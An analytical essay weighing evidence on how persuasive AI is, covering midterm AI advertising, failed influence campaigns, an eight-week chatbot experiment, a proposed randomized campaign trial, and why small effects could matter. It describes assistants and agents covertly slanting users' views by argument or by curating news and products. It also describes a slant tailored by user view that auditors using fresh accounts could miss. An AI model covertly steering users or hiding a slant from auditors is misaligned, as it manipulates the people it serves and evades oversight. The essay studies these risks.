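Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. He points to the midterms, where Republicans spent far more on AI advertisements and lost badly. If those advertisements had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

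Tadepalli also cites the low reply rates to AI texts and the failure of foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. His explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants have already agreed to pay attention.

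The midterm result is weak evidence for this argument. AI's lead over skilled human persuaders depended on long, instant replies in a conversation, which an AI-generated advertisement does not provide. AI may have made advertisements cheaper to produce without making them more persuasive, so their failure would be a poor guide to how persuasive chatbots are.

A single election also has no control group, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. If the advertisements changed minds before the final polls, those polls would already have included the change, and there would have been no late swing to find. Polls can also miss by several points because pollsters misjudge who will vote, and a four-point error would hide an average effect of 0.2 points from AI texts. The results are therefore evidence against a very large effect, such as AI moving most voters by several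 points shortly before the election, but they cannot rule out a small one.

The failed influence campaigns are better evidence about reach than about persuasion. Most people never saw the posts, so the campaigns did not test how persuasive the posts were. OpenAI published that first report in 2024, and since then AI has improved and the people using it have become more skilled.

The eight-week experiment supports Tadepalli's conclusion better than the election does, because it had a control group and measured what happened when people used a chatbot for their own purposes. But it tested only brief, hidden arguments on one issue, so it does not show what would happen to voters who chose to reply to a campaign's chatbot.

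A campaign could answer that question with a fairly small experiment. It would text voters an invitation to talk, then randomly assign those who replied to either a persuasive chatbot or one that discussed something unrelated. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,500 people in each group. The Wisconsin texts drew enough replies for this, if about half of the people who replied also completed a later survey. Comparing everyone who received a text with everyone who did not would take about 200,000 completed surveys in each group to detect an average effect of 0.22 points.

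### Why small effects could still matter

**Close elections.** In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If a campaign had texted all six million voters and shifted their views by an average of 0.07 points, it would have gained about 4,000 votes, assuming each point was worth one percentage point of the vote. That estimate may be too high, because most people whose views shift slightly still vote the same way. Campaigns rarely know in advance which election will be this close, and their opponents can text voters too.

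**Repeated use.** Daily conversations with a chatbot could renew an effect before it fades. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each conversation moves them by 10 points, and 40% of the total effect remains a month later. The effect would eventually rise to nearly 17 points after each conversation and fall to about 7 before the next. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is unlikely once the person has heard the main arguments.

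The eight-week experiment found no clear growth in persuasion over time. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages, but they were no more persuaded. However, even the group with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations over the eight weeks, so the experiment did not test frequent or lengthy persuasion.

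**Trusted assistants and agents.** Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the same assistant, which presented it more favourably to some participants than to others. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. An assistant that people already use can therefore have a lasting effect on their attitudes when they bring up the relevant subject. People who trusted the assistant more also seemed more affected by the hidden messages about basic income, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

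An AI agent, which carries out tasks for its user, could influence that person without arguing for anything, for example by choosing which news stories they read or which three products they compare. This would avoid much of the attention problem, because the user has already asked for help. Velez and colleagues changed their assistant's instructions but did not make it favour biased sources, and they warn that doing so could have a larger effect. Tadepalli explicitly leaves this kind of influence out of his argument.

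**Control by suppliers.** *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that supply it, even if every campaign had equal access. A company could decide which positions its models will argue for. It could also push all its users in the same direction, and no rival could reply in the same conversation.

A crude attempt at covert persuasion would probably fail. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and users quickly noticed. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's words, so independent auditors could find it by asking the same questions repeatedly and looking for changes. Such audits would work best against a slant that every user sees. The assistant in their experiment argued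 in different directions depending on the user's views, and mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. An auditor using an account with no history could easily miss such a slant.
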